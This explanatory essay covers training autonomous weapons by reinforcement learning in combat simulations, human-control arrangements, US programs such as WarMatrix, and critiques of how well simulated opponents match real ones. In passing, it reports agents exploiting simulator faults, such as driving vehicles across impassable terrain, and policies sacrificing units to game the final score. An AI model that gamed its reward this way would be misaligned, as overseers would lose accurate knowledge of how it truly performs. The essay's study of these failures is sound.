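# Training autonomous military systems in wargames and simulations, and whether simulated opponents behave like real ones

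## How a machine is trained in simulated combat

An autonomous military system is a machine that chooses some of its own actions once people have switched it on, such as an uncrewed aircraft that manoeuvres without a pilot or a ship's defences when they fire without waiting for an order. Developers train such systems largely in simulation because real combat is rare and dangerous, nobody can run the same battle twice, and the fastest engagements may leave a person no time to correct the machine. A computer can repeat a simulated battle a million times with small changes. Researchers dispute the assumption that a machine trained to beat a simulated enemy will also behave well against a real one.

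### Wargames and combat simulations

A wargame is a structured contest in which people make decisions for opposing sides in a fictional conflict and then respond to the consequences. *Defense Analysis* (2023), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, treats human decision-making as central to the definition. Players use a map with counters or a computer program. Unlike a military exercise, a wargame doesn't involve moving real forces. A Navy logistics wargame that GAO's auditors watched in May 2022 had over 200 participants.

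A combat simulation is a computer model that calculates what happens when simulated forces move, sense and fire. It may keep track of events in a wargame, but it can also run without human players. The difference matters for training a machine because a wargame produces a modest number of considered human decisions, often with the players' reasons, while a combat simulation produces millions of outcomes without any reasons.

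The US military also sorts simulations by whether the people and systems in them are real. According to the official glossary, as given in Defense.info's *Live, Virtual, and Constructive Training in Modern Combat Aviation*, real people operate real systems in live simulation and simulated systems in virtual simulation. A pilot in a cockpit mock-up is using virtual simulation. AcqNotes' *Simulator Types*, a reference page on defence procurement, lists motor control, decisions and communication as the skills that virtual simulation exercises. In constructive simulation the people are simulated too, although real staff may enter orders. Machines train mostly in constructive simulation, because it is the only kind that can run without waiting for people.

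The scheme fits autonomous machines badly because it has no category for simulated people working real equipment, which roughly describes an uncrewed aircraft on a test range. The boundaries are blurring for human crews as well. In April, Magnuson (2026) reported in *Army Moving Toward ‘Embedded Training’ to Blend Live, Simulated Exercises* that the US Army wants to build its simulators into the equipment soldiers actually use.

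### An aircraft that may not be what it claims

Feldman, Dant and Massey (2019), in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems*, describe a case that makes a useful running example. A large, slow aircraft is on what looks like a hostile approach. Its transponder, the device that answers an electronic identity check, gives a civilian identity, but the enemy has faked such signals before, and there is little time to decide. Suppose that the aircraft is heading for a warship, and that engineers want to train an agent, meaning a program that observes and acts, to handle the encounter. They must first fix what it can observe, what it can do and what it scores for. A simple version might look like this:

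- **Observations:** the aircraft's range, height, speed and heading; the identity that its transponder sends; whether it keeps to a civil air route; whether it has answered the radio; the seconds left before it could do harm.
- **Actions:** keep tracking, call the aircraft by radio, turn the ship, refer the decision to an officer, or fire.
- **Rewards:** a heavy penalty for shooting down a civilian aircraft, a heavy penalty for a hit on the ship, a small penalty for each needless warning or turn.

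The simulator uses the aircraft's true identity to compute the reward but leaves it out of the observations, so the agent has to act without it.

*On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence* (Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues, 2021) describes an "artificial commander" trained at the US Army Research Laboratory to direct a brigade-scale attack in OpSim, a military simulator. The agent observed 17 features, including location, damage, ammunition and the enemies in view, and chose from 12 orders such as "halt", "fire weapon" and "call for fire". It gained one point for each enemy unit destroyed and half a point for each one damaged, and lost the same amounts for its own units. At every step it also received a small penalty for its distance from the objective.

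### The training loop

Training starts from a scenario that sets the forces, terrain, weather and task. Scenarios need to vary enough that the agent cannot simply memorise one battle. For the ship, the designer would vary the air traffic, the approach route and, above all, whether the civilian signal is true. In *Are We Machine Learning Yet?*, van Oijen and Toubman (2021) describe their work on simulated fighter aircraft at the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre. Their training system could start a new scenario once the agent had nothing left to learn from the old one, for example when the missiles had run out, and they found this crucial for fast learning.

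The simulated adversary may be a script, a learned program, a language model or a person. In a parallel experiment, Goecks and colleagues rebuilt the same attack inside StarCraft II, a commercial strategy game. Either a scripted plan or the game's built-in bot controlled the enemy. The bot has ten skill levels, and at the highest it uses information that a player does not have. Another option is self-play, in which the agent fights copies or earlier versions of itself.

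An agent's policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns each observation into an action. An untrained policy picks actions more or less at random, so the ship agent will at first fire on airliners and ignore attackers. In reinforcement learning, the simulator scores each run with the reward, and after every batch of runs the learning algorithm adjusts the network to make actions that led to higher reward more likely. Imitation learning instead trains the policy to copy people's recorded or live decisions. Developers can combine the two, as DeepMind did for AlphaStar, its StarCraft II program.

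After many runs, people review what the policy does, because a high score can come from a fault in the simulator. In early experiments, Goecks and colleagues found that their agent was driving armoured vehicles across terrain that should have been impassable. They report that such exploits often go unnoticed until someone inspects the trained behaviour closely. The engineers then repair the terrain, or change the reward or the scenarios, and train again.

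Finally, the engineers freeze the policy so that it no longer learns, and test it. Before the test in the OpSim work, 39 parallel processes had generated 212,000 simulated battles in 44 hours. Over 100 test battles, the frozen policy lost an average of 0.4 units, compared with about 4 for a commander program that military experts had written from doctrine. It also raised enemy losses from 5.4 units to 8.4. It did this by sending only its most lethal armoured and infantry companies into the fight and holding the vulnerable units back. The margin is large, but the test took place in the same simulator as the training, so it measures how well the policy had learned OpSim and gives little evidence of how it would perform against an enemy that behaves differently.

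### What the training maximises

Reinforcement learning has a standard mathematical objective, the expected discounted sum of rewards:

J(π) = E( r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + γ³ r₃ + … )

Here π is the policy and J(π) is its overall score. The terms r₀, r₁, r₂, … are the rewards at successive time steps. The discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. E is the expected value, which is the average over all the ways a run might go, given the mix of scenarios, the adversary's behaviour, chance in sensors and weapons, and any randomness in the policy. Training searches for the policy with the highest J, which measures average performance only in the simulator and against its simulated adversary.

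The discount factor, γ, changes how an agent behaves. With γ at 0.99, a reward 100 steps away keeps about 37 per cent of its value; with γ at 0.9, it keeps less than a hundredth of one per cent. If the ship agent takes one step per second, the lower setting gives almost no weight to a missile hit that comes 100 seconds after the mistake that allowed it. Goecks and colleagues cite an experiment by Boron and Darken on small simulated engagements, in which the choice of discount factor led the agent to follow different military principles, such as massing forces.

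The rewards also determine how sure the agent must be that an aircraft is hostile before shooting it down. Let p be the probability that the aircraft is hostile, given everything the agent can observe. Let C be the penalty for shooting down a civilian aircraft and H the penalty for a hit on the ship. For simplicity, assume that a hostile aircraft always hits the ship if left alone and that firing always stops it. Firing then has an expected penalty of (1 − p) × C and holding fire has an expected penalty of p × H, so firing scores better whenever p is greater than C / (C + H). If the penalties are equal, the agent should fire once the aircraft is more likely than not to be hostile. If C is ten times H, it should hold fire until p passes about 91 per cent. The person who sets the penalties therefore chooses this threshold, perhaps without realising it. Real reward functions have more parts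 and are harder to interpret. Goecks and colleagues observed that learned policies would sacrifice units whenever this raised the final score, and found it hard to balance a penalty for losses against the other goals.

### How much practice a simple task can take

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California maintains JCATS, the Joint Conflict and Tactical Simulation, which models forces on land, at sea and in the air. *AI-Enabled Conflict Simulation*, a page in the documentation of Abmarl, a software library for training agents, describes an experiment at the laboratory in which engineers connected JCATS to reinforcement learning and gave an agent a simple task. One infantry unit had to cross a maze of buildings and fences to reach a waypoint, with no enemy present. The agent observed only its own position, and each of its moves took 50 seconds of simulated time.

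Before using JCATS, the engineers built a crude substitute, a 20-by-20 grid with barriers in about the same places, which produced data 300 times faster. They used it to choose what the agent should observe and how to score it. An agent that could see the squares around it learned the route in 132,000 steps, which took about a minute. An agent that knew only its own position and was penalized for bumping into walls needed 2.5 million steps and half an hour. Without the penalties, it needed 300,000 steps and two minutes, and the engineers used this version in JCATS.

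The engineers then ran 256 copies of JCATS in parallel for ten days and collected 136 million training steps. At 50 simulated seconds a step, that is roughly 215 years of walking. The task required less training than this. After one hour, the policy was already moving the unit in broadly the right direction, but the engineers let the run continue to push their computing infrastructure. Over the extra days, the policy learned to steer more precisely around particular obstacles. Even the quick trials on the grid took hundreds of thousands of steps for a problem that a person can solve by glancing at a map.

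Training at this scale is hard to combine with human participation. JCATS has an interactive mode that slows the simulation so that a user can keep up, but the Livermore engineers found it too slow for reinforcement learning. JCATS also has a fast mode, but it accepts only plans written in advance, so they built a new interface that ran quickly and still accepted a new order at each step.

### Fidelity, validity and the gap between simulated and real conflict

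Fidelity is how closely a simulation matches the thing it represents, in detail and in behaviour. Validity is whether the simulation is accurate enough for a particular use. *DoD Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation* (2024), an instruction that binds the whole US Department of Defense, defines validation as determining how accurately a model represents the real world "from the perspective of the specific intended use". To validate a simulation, people compare it with a referent, which is a body of real-world data or knowledge.

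A simulation can have one of these properties without the other. Livermore's grid had very low fidelity but was good enough for choosing a reward, though it would not be suitable for estimating how fast infantry cross a town. A naval simulator might reproduce every wave and radar echo and still be invalid for training the ship agent because its attackers never fake a civilian signal. In a 2004 thesis, Roza called fidelity essential to any proper assessment of validity and also one of the main drivers of a simulation's cost.

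The fidelity gap, the difference between simulated and real conflict, has three parts. One is physics, which covers how vehicles move, how weapons fly and what they destroy. The armoured vehicles on impassable ground exploited an error of this kind. Running a simulation faster than real time, as reinforcement learning requires, can add to such errors. Van Oijen and Toubman found that some platforms became inaccurate when they ran that fast.

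A simulated radar may also deliver a clean, continuous track of an approaching aircraft where a real one would lose it in clutter, report it late or confuse it with another aircraft nearby. Van Oijen and Toubman list differences in sensor models, navigation, weapons and dynamics among the reasons a policy may behave unexpectedly outside the environment it was trained in. Sim-to-real transfer refers to how well a policy still works when it is moved from a simulator to real equipment.

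The remaining part is the opponent's behaviour. If this is modelled wrongly, the ship agent can make serious errors even when the physics and sensors are simulated perfectly. Suppose that a certain flight pattern is eight times as common among attackers as among airliners, and that half the aircraft in the training scenarios are attackers. An aircraft flying this pattern in training is hostile 89 per cent of the time, so the agent learns to fire if both kinds of error carry the same penalty. In waters where only one aircraft in a thousand is an attacker, the same pattern indicates an attacker in fewer than one in a hundred cases, but the agent still fires. Its training score would not reveal the problem, because the score was measured in a simulator with the same unrealistic share of attackers.

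Engineers can measure an aircraft's turning circle and test a radar on a range, but estimating how often a foreign navy would send attackers under civilian identities takes judgement. The Department of Defense leaves that judgement to intelligence officers, and its Defense Intelligence Agency has the final say on whether a simulation represents foreign forces accurately.

### Degrees of human involvement

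How much harm a badly trained policy can do depends on what role people have when it acts. In a human-in-the-loop arrangement, the machine informs or recommends, and a person decides before anything happens. Feldman and colleagues describe four ways the ship's system might present the doubtful aircraft. It could declare the aircraft hostile and offer a weapon lock, declare it friendly and open a channel to warn it, show a ranked list of options, or display only the raw data. They expect the ranked list, which seems to respect human judgement most, to fail in practice because an operator who has seen the top option prove right often enough will simply select it, and will do so faster under time pressure. They did not test this experimentally, but accident research on people's trust in automation lends it some support.

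Human-on-the-loop usually means that the machine acts by itself while a person supervises and can step in. The ship agent, for example, would fire unless an officer stopped it within the seconds available. Feldman and colleagues instead use the term for a system in which people take no part in the live decision and work offline, analysing the machine's strategies and improving them during training. For this training, Feldman's team proposes wargames slow enough for experts to teach through. The two meanings are easy to confuse but place very different demands on training, because a supervisor who can stop the machine can catch at least some of the errors that remain after training.

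Feldman and colleagues also describe two arrangements with even less human control. In one, people only choose when and where the machine is free to act, and then activate it. In the other, they only examine the records after the fighting is over. Aegis, the US Navy's ship-defence system, already has elements of advance control. The paper says that before each deployment, a board of officers and senior enlisted crew reviews the mission and prepares packages of semi-automatic and fully automatic behaviour, which the captain can activate at sea.

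## The case for training offline under human direction

The doctrine board on an Aegis ship thinks through its decisions before the ship sails because the crew may have no time to do so once missiles are in the air. Feldman and colleagues start from the same constraint. They expect combat to become too fast for anyone to supervise, and they expect people to stop making real decisions even before then because they trust the machine. In their argument, people therefore have to exercise judgement earlier, during training, which is the purpose of the slow wargames. The paper reports no experiment, so the case rests entirely on its reasoning.

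### Combat that outruns its supervisors

A missile that comes over the horizon 25 kilometres from a ship, flying at 700 metres a second, arrives in about 36 seconds. An officer who faces eight of them at once has between four and five seconds for each. There is even less time in computer networks, where defensive software often responds to an intrusion within milliseconds.

Feldman and colleagues compare what happens to judgement at such speeds to what happens in unarmed combat. Two fighters first circle and size each other up, then trade blows too quickly for thought. A good fighter can still respond to an opening with a complicated and apparently calculated move, because practice has made it a reflex. They cite an example from *The Book of Five Rings*, a classic Japanese work on martial arts, in which the fighter trains until a lowered guard is enough to set off the strike. An autonomous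 weapon would likewise act on what it had learned in practice, so practice is where people could still influence it. Feldman and colleagues limit the analogy to evenly matched opponents, because a mismatch would probably end in a rout.

Competition can leave people no time to think even where physics allows it. Military planners often describe combat using US Air Force officer John Boyd's model, a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting that each side tries to finish before the other. If machines keep improving a force's results in this race, Feldman and colleagues expect commanders to gradually reduce the operator's role, first to supervision and finally to watching over a kill switch.

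US officials now describe speed of this kind as an achievement. Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a House subcommittee in *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) that AI tools had cut targeting times "from days into seconds" in Operation Epic Fury, this year's US campaign in the Middle East. In July the Army took an experimental planning program called COA-GPT to a large exercise in California. Its designers want it to reduce planning from days or hours to seconds, according to the Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026).

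Both examples concern staff work. They show how much commanders value speed, but not that a person would be unable to keep up. Physics determines a missile's flight time, but the pressure to plan a strike in seconds comes largely from the fear that an opponent will do it first, and governments could reduce that pressure by agreement. Feldman and colleagues allow for this when they expect people to become peripheral in combat "barring regulation through treaty".

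Requiring a person to approve each action is the obvious safeguard, but the paper predicts that operators will come to give approval without scrutiny, as with the ranked list of options for the doubtful aircraft. It cites the Patriot air-defence system in Iraq, where trust in the machine contributed to friendly-fire losses. It argues that designers should generally assume that an operator who hands over any part of a decision to the machine has handed over all of it.

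The Pentagon has since started building a system with the features that worry them. In *Pentagon Launches 'Agent Network' to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management*, Edwards (2026) reported in June that Agent Network would scan intelligence and give commanders structured options within seconds, while people kept authority over targeting. The department has promised rigorous testing. A useful test would be to put bad options at the top of the list and count how often commanders under time pressure reject them.

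### Mentors whose influence can be traced

To keep the ranked list from becoming a formality, Feldman and colleagues propose that known individuals, whom they call mentors, train the system. The mentors would teach it for the current deployment and under that deployment's rules of engagement, the orders that govern when a force may fire. The operator could then trace a recommendation back to the mentor whose teaching led to it.

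On the ship facing the doubtful aircraft, the screen might rank "call the aircraft by radio" above "fire" and show that this ranking came mainly from sessions with a particular air-defence officer. The operator may know the officer, and know that she has never dealt with faked civilian signals, and could take that into account, which would not be possible if the ranking were anonymous. After the deployment, engineers would add what the system had learned from its mentors to the underlying models, so that later versions began with recent experience.

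Another argument for training under human direction is that it can build in legal and ethical limits. A military system has to behave properly in settings as different as a peacetime exercise and the escort of an enemy envoy to a peace conference, and designers cannot foresee all of them. A mentor who knows the coming mission can at least train it for the likely ones.

A neural network usually spreads what it learns across many internal weights, and the paper gives no procedure for tracing a given ranking to a particular mentor's lessons. It accepts that machines may never truly explain their actions, and asks only that a system reveal the sources from which it learned a behaviour. Even a perfect trace would identify the mentor but would not show that the lesson was right or that it fitted the case at hand. A respected name beside the first option might also make operators quicker to approve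 it, which would strengthen the habit the proposal is meant to break.

They introduce mentors for systems in which a person still makes the live decision. They say only that the arrangement "may be possible" for weapons that act by themselves. Nobody would read the mentor's name before such a weapon fired, so the trace would be useful afterwards, to investigators and the people retraining the system.

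### Slow scenarios and a catalogue of hard cases

Mentors would have to teach these faster weapons entirely in advance, away from operations. Feldman and colleagues say this depends on wargames and simulations slow enough "to elicit meaningful training from expert human cognition". In a slowed version of the ship scenario, an expert could stop when the civilian signal appeared, ask what else the radar showed, try a radio warning and see what followed. The machine would later apply the lesson at its own speed.

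They want people to lead such scenarios continually, which they say "increases the odds" that the trained system reflects the realities of the battlespace. They take this point from Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* but don't measure the increase. The reasoning is plausible where opponents change their methods, since a policy frozen last year was not trained against a deception the enemy adopted this spring. But it also assumes that the people leading the scenarios know about the deception. If they don't, more sessions will make the system behave more like them without preparing it any better for the enemy.

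Experts can review only a small share of what a simulator produces, so the choice of which moments to show them matters. The paper suggests that a separate classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, could catalogue adversary behaviour near the limits of what the system has learned. The classifier might find those limits by looking for decisions where the system is choosing among several options whose outcomes could differ widely.

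The ship agent's penalties can show how this might work. Let a hit on the ship cost 1 and the loss of a civilian aircraft cost 10. If the agent estimates a 90 per cent chance that the aircraft is hostile, the expected penalties are:

- **Firing:** (1 − 0.9) × 10 = 1.0
- **Holding fire:** 0.9 × 1 = 0.9

The agent holds fire by a narrow margin. Holding fire could lead to anything from no harm to a missile hitting the ship, while firing could have destroyed an airliner. The classifier would add this encounter to the catalogue for an expert to examine. If the estimate were 10 per cent, firing would have an expected penalty of 9 and holding fire one of 0.1. The choice wouldn't be close, so the classifier wouldn't add the encounter.

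In this version, the method depends on the agent's own estimate. Suppose an enemy aircraft uses a new kind of deception, and the agent gives a 99 per cent probability that it is an airliner. The choice then seems easy, so the classifier skips a case that an expert needed to see. A catalogue built from uncertain cases would miss the agent's high-confidence errors. Human-led scenarios could find some of those errors if someone thought to stage the deception.

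Feldman and colleagues believe that commercial games already use much of this arrangement. In StarCraft competitions, people improve a program between matches and leave it to play alone. From a machine-learning perspective, they think an autonomous Aegis battlegroup differs from StarCraft II in "scale and consequences". If they are right, methods that succeed in the game need more computing power and much more care before they can run a group of warships. Success in the game is weaker evidence about war if the two also differ in kind.

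The authors would still prefer that nobody needed the method. They think it would be foolish for the United States not to do research while other countries are arming themselves with AI, but they would hold back lethal autonomous weapons until these could outperform people and machines working together, including in making ethically acceptable choices. They conclude that a better answer "may be" to support regulation and prohibition, as with chemical and biological weapons. They therefore offer offline training as a plan for what to do if governments fail to agree on such limits and build the weapons anyway.

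### Ender's Foundry

The US government shares the enthusiasm for simulation but has much less of this reluctance. In January the Department of War (2026), as the Department of Defense now calls itself, issued *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, a six-page memorandum from Secretary Pete Hegseth. Hegseth wrote that "speed wins" and that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment". The memorandum doesn't define alignment, which in AI research usually means the match between what a system does and what people intend. The strategy accepts some misbehaviour in order to be first, whereas Feldman's paper would hold a weapon back until it had been proven.

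The strategy also doesn't settle how much control people should keep. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) points out that the strategy doesn't mention ethical use and requires contracts to permit "any lawful use", but doesn't explicitly rescind the department's older preference for meaningful human control. Commanders could interpret that omission in different ways.

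Ender's Foundry is one of seven "pace-setting projects" in the strategy. Its name appears to come from *Ender's Game*, Orson Scott Card's 1985 novel in which children train for war in simulated battles. The project's stated purpose is to speed up AI-enabled simulation, and the feedback from simulation to development and operations, so that the United States stays ahead of opponents who use AI. In May, Stanley described it more fully as an advanced simulation environment for improving how people and machines work together and for developing new tactics. He said it involves data from live exercises and a partnership with the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon's experimental research agency.

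Using live-exercise data partly addresses the worry that a machine will learn only the quirks of its simulator. Exercises record real vehicles, real sensors and tired people, though friendly troops normally play the enemy. Neither Hegseth nor Stanley describes Ender's Foundry as including experts who correct a machine at a human pace, so it supports the general case for learning in simulation more clearly than the case for slow, mentor-led training.

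The strategy required each pace-setting project to hold a first demonstration with its intended users within six months, so Ender's Foundry had until 9 July 2026. No public result has come to light. In May, Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) described the project only as a way to accelerate simulation and testing, and mentioned a call for industry proposals only for Swarm Forge, a sister project on drone swarms. Jamison (2026), in *DOW CDAO Selects 25 Companies for Crucible 2 Swarm Forge Initiative*, reported that Swarm Forge had drawn 133 submissions and chosen 25 companies for a June event in Florida. Work on Ender's Foundry may be classified, and for now outsiders can judge it only by its aims.

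The need for such training is likely to grow. On 2 December, Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that officials had set deadlines for a new autonomous warfare command, which Hegseth had proposed two months earlier.

### WarMatrix

The Air Force's older wargames take 12 to 18 months, rely on people's judgement to settle what happens, and have no connection to combat simulations, according to *Department of the Air Force AI Strategy Fast Follow-Project WarMatrix*, a set of Air Force briefing slides. WarMatrix connects wargames to simulations, so players make the decisions and a physics-based simulation works out each engagement.

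The US Air Force first used WarMatrix in March 2026, at a two-week wargame in Virginia. Stassis (2026) reported in *US Air Force debuts operational AI wargame system* that more than 150 people attended and players completed more than six moves, each covering 24 hours of the fictional war. The Air Force presents the system as a way for people and machines to work together, with human judgement still at the centre of planning. Its slides include the claim that WarMatrix cuts the time needed to develop a wargame or an operational plan by 70 to 80 per cent, but no explanation of how this was measured.

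That saving is in preparing the game, and is separate from the better-known target for simulation speed. In November 2025 the U.S. Air Force asked industry for technology that would "ideally" run simulations at up to 10,000 times real time. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Wants to Transform Its Wargames with AI* instead gives the figure as 10,000 simulations for every decision, which would show planners a spread of likely outcomes. Either way, the figure is a goal, and the reports of the March game give no running speed.

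WarMatrix serves planners, analysts and students. It contains much of what a training ground for weapons would need, although the Air Force does not describe it as one. Its design includes a component for game theory and reinforcement learning, and its roadmap includes games between users and an AI. The system also logs events so that analysts can trace an outcome back to the decisions behind it, and a mentor scheme would depend on such records.

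It would also depend on a simulation that can represent confusion. Eliahu Niewood, who directs the Air Force's studies and analysis, said on 30 November that the service would use the same AI tools for both sides in future wargames. *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* (Losey, 2026) also quotes him as saying that the fog of war, even on the American side, "is not something we really know how to incorporate". Niewood hopes that AI imitations of commanders and operators may help. This is a serious gap for the ship agent, because missing and false information makes the approaching aircraft a hard case.

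### Fast machines and slow teachers

A machine that learns by trial and error benefits from every increase in simulation speed because it can fight more battles in the same time, but human teachers need slower simulations. At the Air Force's target of 10,000 times real time, a simulated day lasts less than nine seconds. Six days of the March wargame would be over in under a minute, though the people who played it took two weeks. An expert who wanted half an hour to think through a 36-second missile attack would need the simulation to run at one-fiftieth of real speed, 500,000 times slower than the target.

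Ten experts teaching this way for eight hours a day would get through 32,000 attacks in a 200-day working year. The Army Research Laboratory's artificial commander fought that many simulated battles in under seven hours.

Proponents can answer that a machine can learn as much from one human lesson as from many unguided trials. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, trained for about 40 days and played 29 million games against itself. Feldman and colleagues note that human guidance can shorten reinforcement learning considerably, because people often recognise a mistake long before the machine does. Engineers could also run the simulation at full speed and slow it down only for the encounters in the catalogue. The paper doesn't combine its proposals in this way, but doing so would reserve the experts' time for the encounters where the policy was least certain. The machine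 would still have to generalise from each correction to other encounters.

Replacing the machine often would make the teaching harder to sustain. The Department of War wants its forces to have the latest commercial AI models within 30 days of public release. If systems that mentors had trained were replaced on a similar schedule, engineers would have to transfer the lessons to each new model, or the mentors would have to start again.

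The armed forces are already arranging contests between people and learning machines, but to train the people. Harper (2026), in *Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament*, reported that Marine Corps University would run an online tournament with simulated drone swarms and carrier groups from 1 December 2026 to 1 April 2027. The opponent is an AI that adapts its strategy during play. After each game, participants can ask a language model about their weaknesses and how to make better decisions, which is roughly the help that Feldman's mentors would give the machine.

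## The case against trusting simulated opponents, and the case for limited use

Training an autonomous system in simulation works only if the simulated opponent behaves enough like the real one. Sceptics doubt that anyone can build such an opponent, because combat models rest on little evidence and a real enemy will change its methods once it has met the system. They add that a computer can make a guess look like a measurement. Others would use simulation to find a system's faults, but would not accept it as proof that the system is ready for war.

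### The base of sand

One of the most lasting criticisms of combat models came from people who built them. In December 1989, a small group of senior scientists met at RAND, a US research institute, to discuss the state of the field. They came from RAND, Lawrence Livermore and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, and all had designed and used military models. *The Base of Sand Problem* (Davis and Blumenthal, 1991) drew on that meeting and called the Pentagon's whole approach to combat models "fatally flawed".

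Their main complaint was that the Pentagon spent heavily on computers and networks but very little on checking whether the assumptions about combat were true. Organisations would accept a new model because it produced the same results as the old one faster, or because its results matched the most senior officer's impressions. Some detailed models predicted losses far above anything in the historical record. In early 1989, when NATO was considering deep cuts, officials asked how few divisions could still cover the front. Analysts gave answers between 15 and 45, and at first mentioned no uncertainty.

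People had already learned the wrong lessons from these models. Large wargames led officers to believe that an attack fails without a big advantage in numbers, because the models understated the effects of surprise and fast manoeuvre. The games also limited the speed of Soviet attacks to what Western officers found believable, although Soviet doctrine called for faster ones. Davis and Blumenthal call this mirror-imaging. The designer of the ship scenario would make the same mistake if they left out faked civilian signals because their own navy would never send them.

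An officer who learns a wrong lesson from a game also has history, exercises and colleagues to correct it, whereas the ship agent has only its simulator. Davis and Blumenthal observe that a small expert team can work around flaws in a model it knows well, but that the danger of serious error rises enormously when other people use the model as a black box. A learning agent is an extreme case of such a user, because it has no other source of information about war and its training rewards it for exploiting any flaw that raises its score.

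The complaint dates from well before 1991. According to The Dupuy Institute's *Wargaming Multi-Domain Battle* (2017), a RAND analyst called in 1975 for "a major reallocating of talent from model building to fundamental empirical work". In 1980 GAO described the scientific understanding of conventional war as "in a relatively primitive state". Davis (2010), in *Paradigm-Level Issues in M&S*, saw "distinct progress" at the Pentagon but found that organisations still resisted serious analysis of uncertainty. He also argued that models should not omit leadership or determination just because nobody can measure them, since omitting them amounts to assuming they make no difference.

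Davis and Blumenthal took their examples from their own careers and did not survey the field. They considered only models of battles at battalion size and above, leaving out engineering models of single weapons. Their argument is therefore strongest against simulated commanders and much weaker against simulated physics.

### An enemy that has met the machine

More research could make simulated opponents more realistic in some respects, but it cannot supply records of behaviour that does not exist yet. Armed forces hide their doctrine in peacetime and revise it when they meet a new weapon. Even perfect intelligence on how a foreign navy attacks today would describe a navy that has never faced the ship agent. After losing a few aircraft, that navy would start looking for situations the agent handles badly. If the agent's policy is frozen, a deception that works once can keep working until engineers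 retrain it.

The training objective from earlier, J(π), also depends on the adversary's behaviour, b, so it can be written as J(π, b). Training maximises J(π, b₀), where b₀ is the behaviour the designers assumed. In war the enemy reacts to the policy, so the score that matters is J(π, b(π)), where b(π) is the enemy's behaviour after encountering π. Another million battles against b₀ would improve the policy's score against b₀ but provide no information about b(π).

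Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet in the Second World War, later told the Naval War College that its officers had gamed the war with Japan so often that nothing surprised them except the kamikaze attacks. *Too Much Tech Can Ruin Wargames* (Compton, Mroszczyk and Tattar, 2025) quotes him to show how much simple wargames can teach. His remark is weak evidence of that, because he was a guest complimenting his hosts. But the exception he named supports the sceptics, because the officers had not foreseen a tactic that Japan adopted only late in the war, when its conventional air attacks were failing.

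The enemy can adapt only within limits. New aircraft take years to build, a large aircraft cannot turn like a fighter, and a navy that hides behind civilian signals puts its own country's airliners at risk. A machine might also win a short war before the enemy works out how to beat it. The enemy's ability to adapt is therefore a reason to doubt that an advantage gained in training will last, but it doesn't show that the machine never has one.

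### False precision

Compton and his co-authors, who run wargames at the US Naval War College, point out that players can ask a human umpire to explain a ruling, such as whether an aircraft carrier survives a missile salvo, and can argue with it. People often accept the same ruling from a computer without question.

A simulated hit rate can be very misleading if the simulation wrongly assumes how attackers behave. Suppose it assumes that one attacker in ten fakes a civilian identity. Those attackers hit the ship 80 per cent of the time and the others 5 per cent, so the overall hit rate is 0.1 × 80 + 0.9 × 5, or 12.5 per cent. A million simulated attacks will give that figure to within about a tenth of a percentage point. But if half of the real attackers fake their identity, the rate is 42.5 per cent. The error of 30 percentage points is about 300 times the reported margin, which covers only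 chance variation within the simulation.

Larger simulations contain many such guesses. Someone has to write rules for how each enemy ship and aircraft will behave in almost every encounter, and Compton and colleagues warn that the errors compound across thousands of platforms and several days of fighting. They fear that players will learn to beat "a contrived model of adversary behavior" and that commanders will then change real war plans to match. Human players would learn to beat the model as an unwanted side effect, but reinforcement learning trains a system specifically to do so.

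In Defense One's *Should I use AI in my wargame?* (2025), the RAND political scientists Stephen Worman and Bryan Rooney sort the uses of AI by whether the topic is familiar and whether the game method is established. They are fairly comfortable with AI on familiar topics, where analysts can check its results by other means. They see the most danger when the method is new and the topic is poorly understood. Preparing an autonomous weapon for an enemy that has never faced one fits that description. Language models have improved a great deal since the article was written, but analysts still have no real enemy commander to check them against.

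These warnings are based on professional experience, and neither article reports an experiment. Compton and his colleagues also have a stake in the dispute, because they were answering critics who call their college's methods outdated, but the arithmetic is correct whether or not those critics are right.

### Wargames and models give different evidence

Part of the confusion may come from the word "wargame". Wargaming Weekly's newsletter round-up *Are we ready for AI-powered wargaming?* reports that William Marcellino, who has worked at RAND, fears people are losing the distinction between wargaming and modelling as they bring in AI. Tuck (2026), in *Wargaming, AI, and the Missing Middle*, observes that defence organisations now apply the label to more and more activities. Some projects combine wargaming and modelling. CSIAC's *Generative AI Wargaming Promises to Accelerate Mission Analysis*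 describes an effort at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory to connect language models to AFSIM, a combat simulation that the US military commonly uses.

The distinction matters because people in a wargame can do things that no designer wrote down. The foreword to Marine Corps University's *Forging Wargamers* compares a simulation without people to a very good model of how a ball moves, which reveals little about football. If programs play every role in a wargame, the result may still be useful, but it does not show what people would decide. A developer who says that an agent has "won a thousand wargames" may mean only that the agent beat a scripted opponent a thousand times.

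Specialists disagree about how deep the difference goes. The Dupuy Institute's *Paul Davis (RAND) on Bugaboos* (2019) records that Davis noticed a split at a 2016 workshop between people who regard human gaming as a kind of modelling and people who think it is something else entirely. He and Blumenthal had classed wargames as models. *Might Wargaming be Another Instance Where “Anything You Can Do, AI Can Do Better”?* (Ellison and Shepherd, 2024), which was not peer reviewed, treats a wargame as a thought experiment. For Ellison and Shepherd, a player's decision is valid evidence if it faithfully reflects how that player understood the situation, even if it leads to a loss. Reinforcement learning evaluates the same decision only by the reward that follows.

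### The proponents' reply to the sceptics

Proponents can answer that real combat data are even scarcer. A navy may go decades without facing a serious missile attack, and the existing records describe older weapons. Davis and Blumenthal themselves wrote that there was "no choice but to use models more extensively", because money and politics would limit field exercises. In exercises, too, friendly troops play the enemy according to somebody's idea of how it fights.

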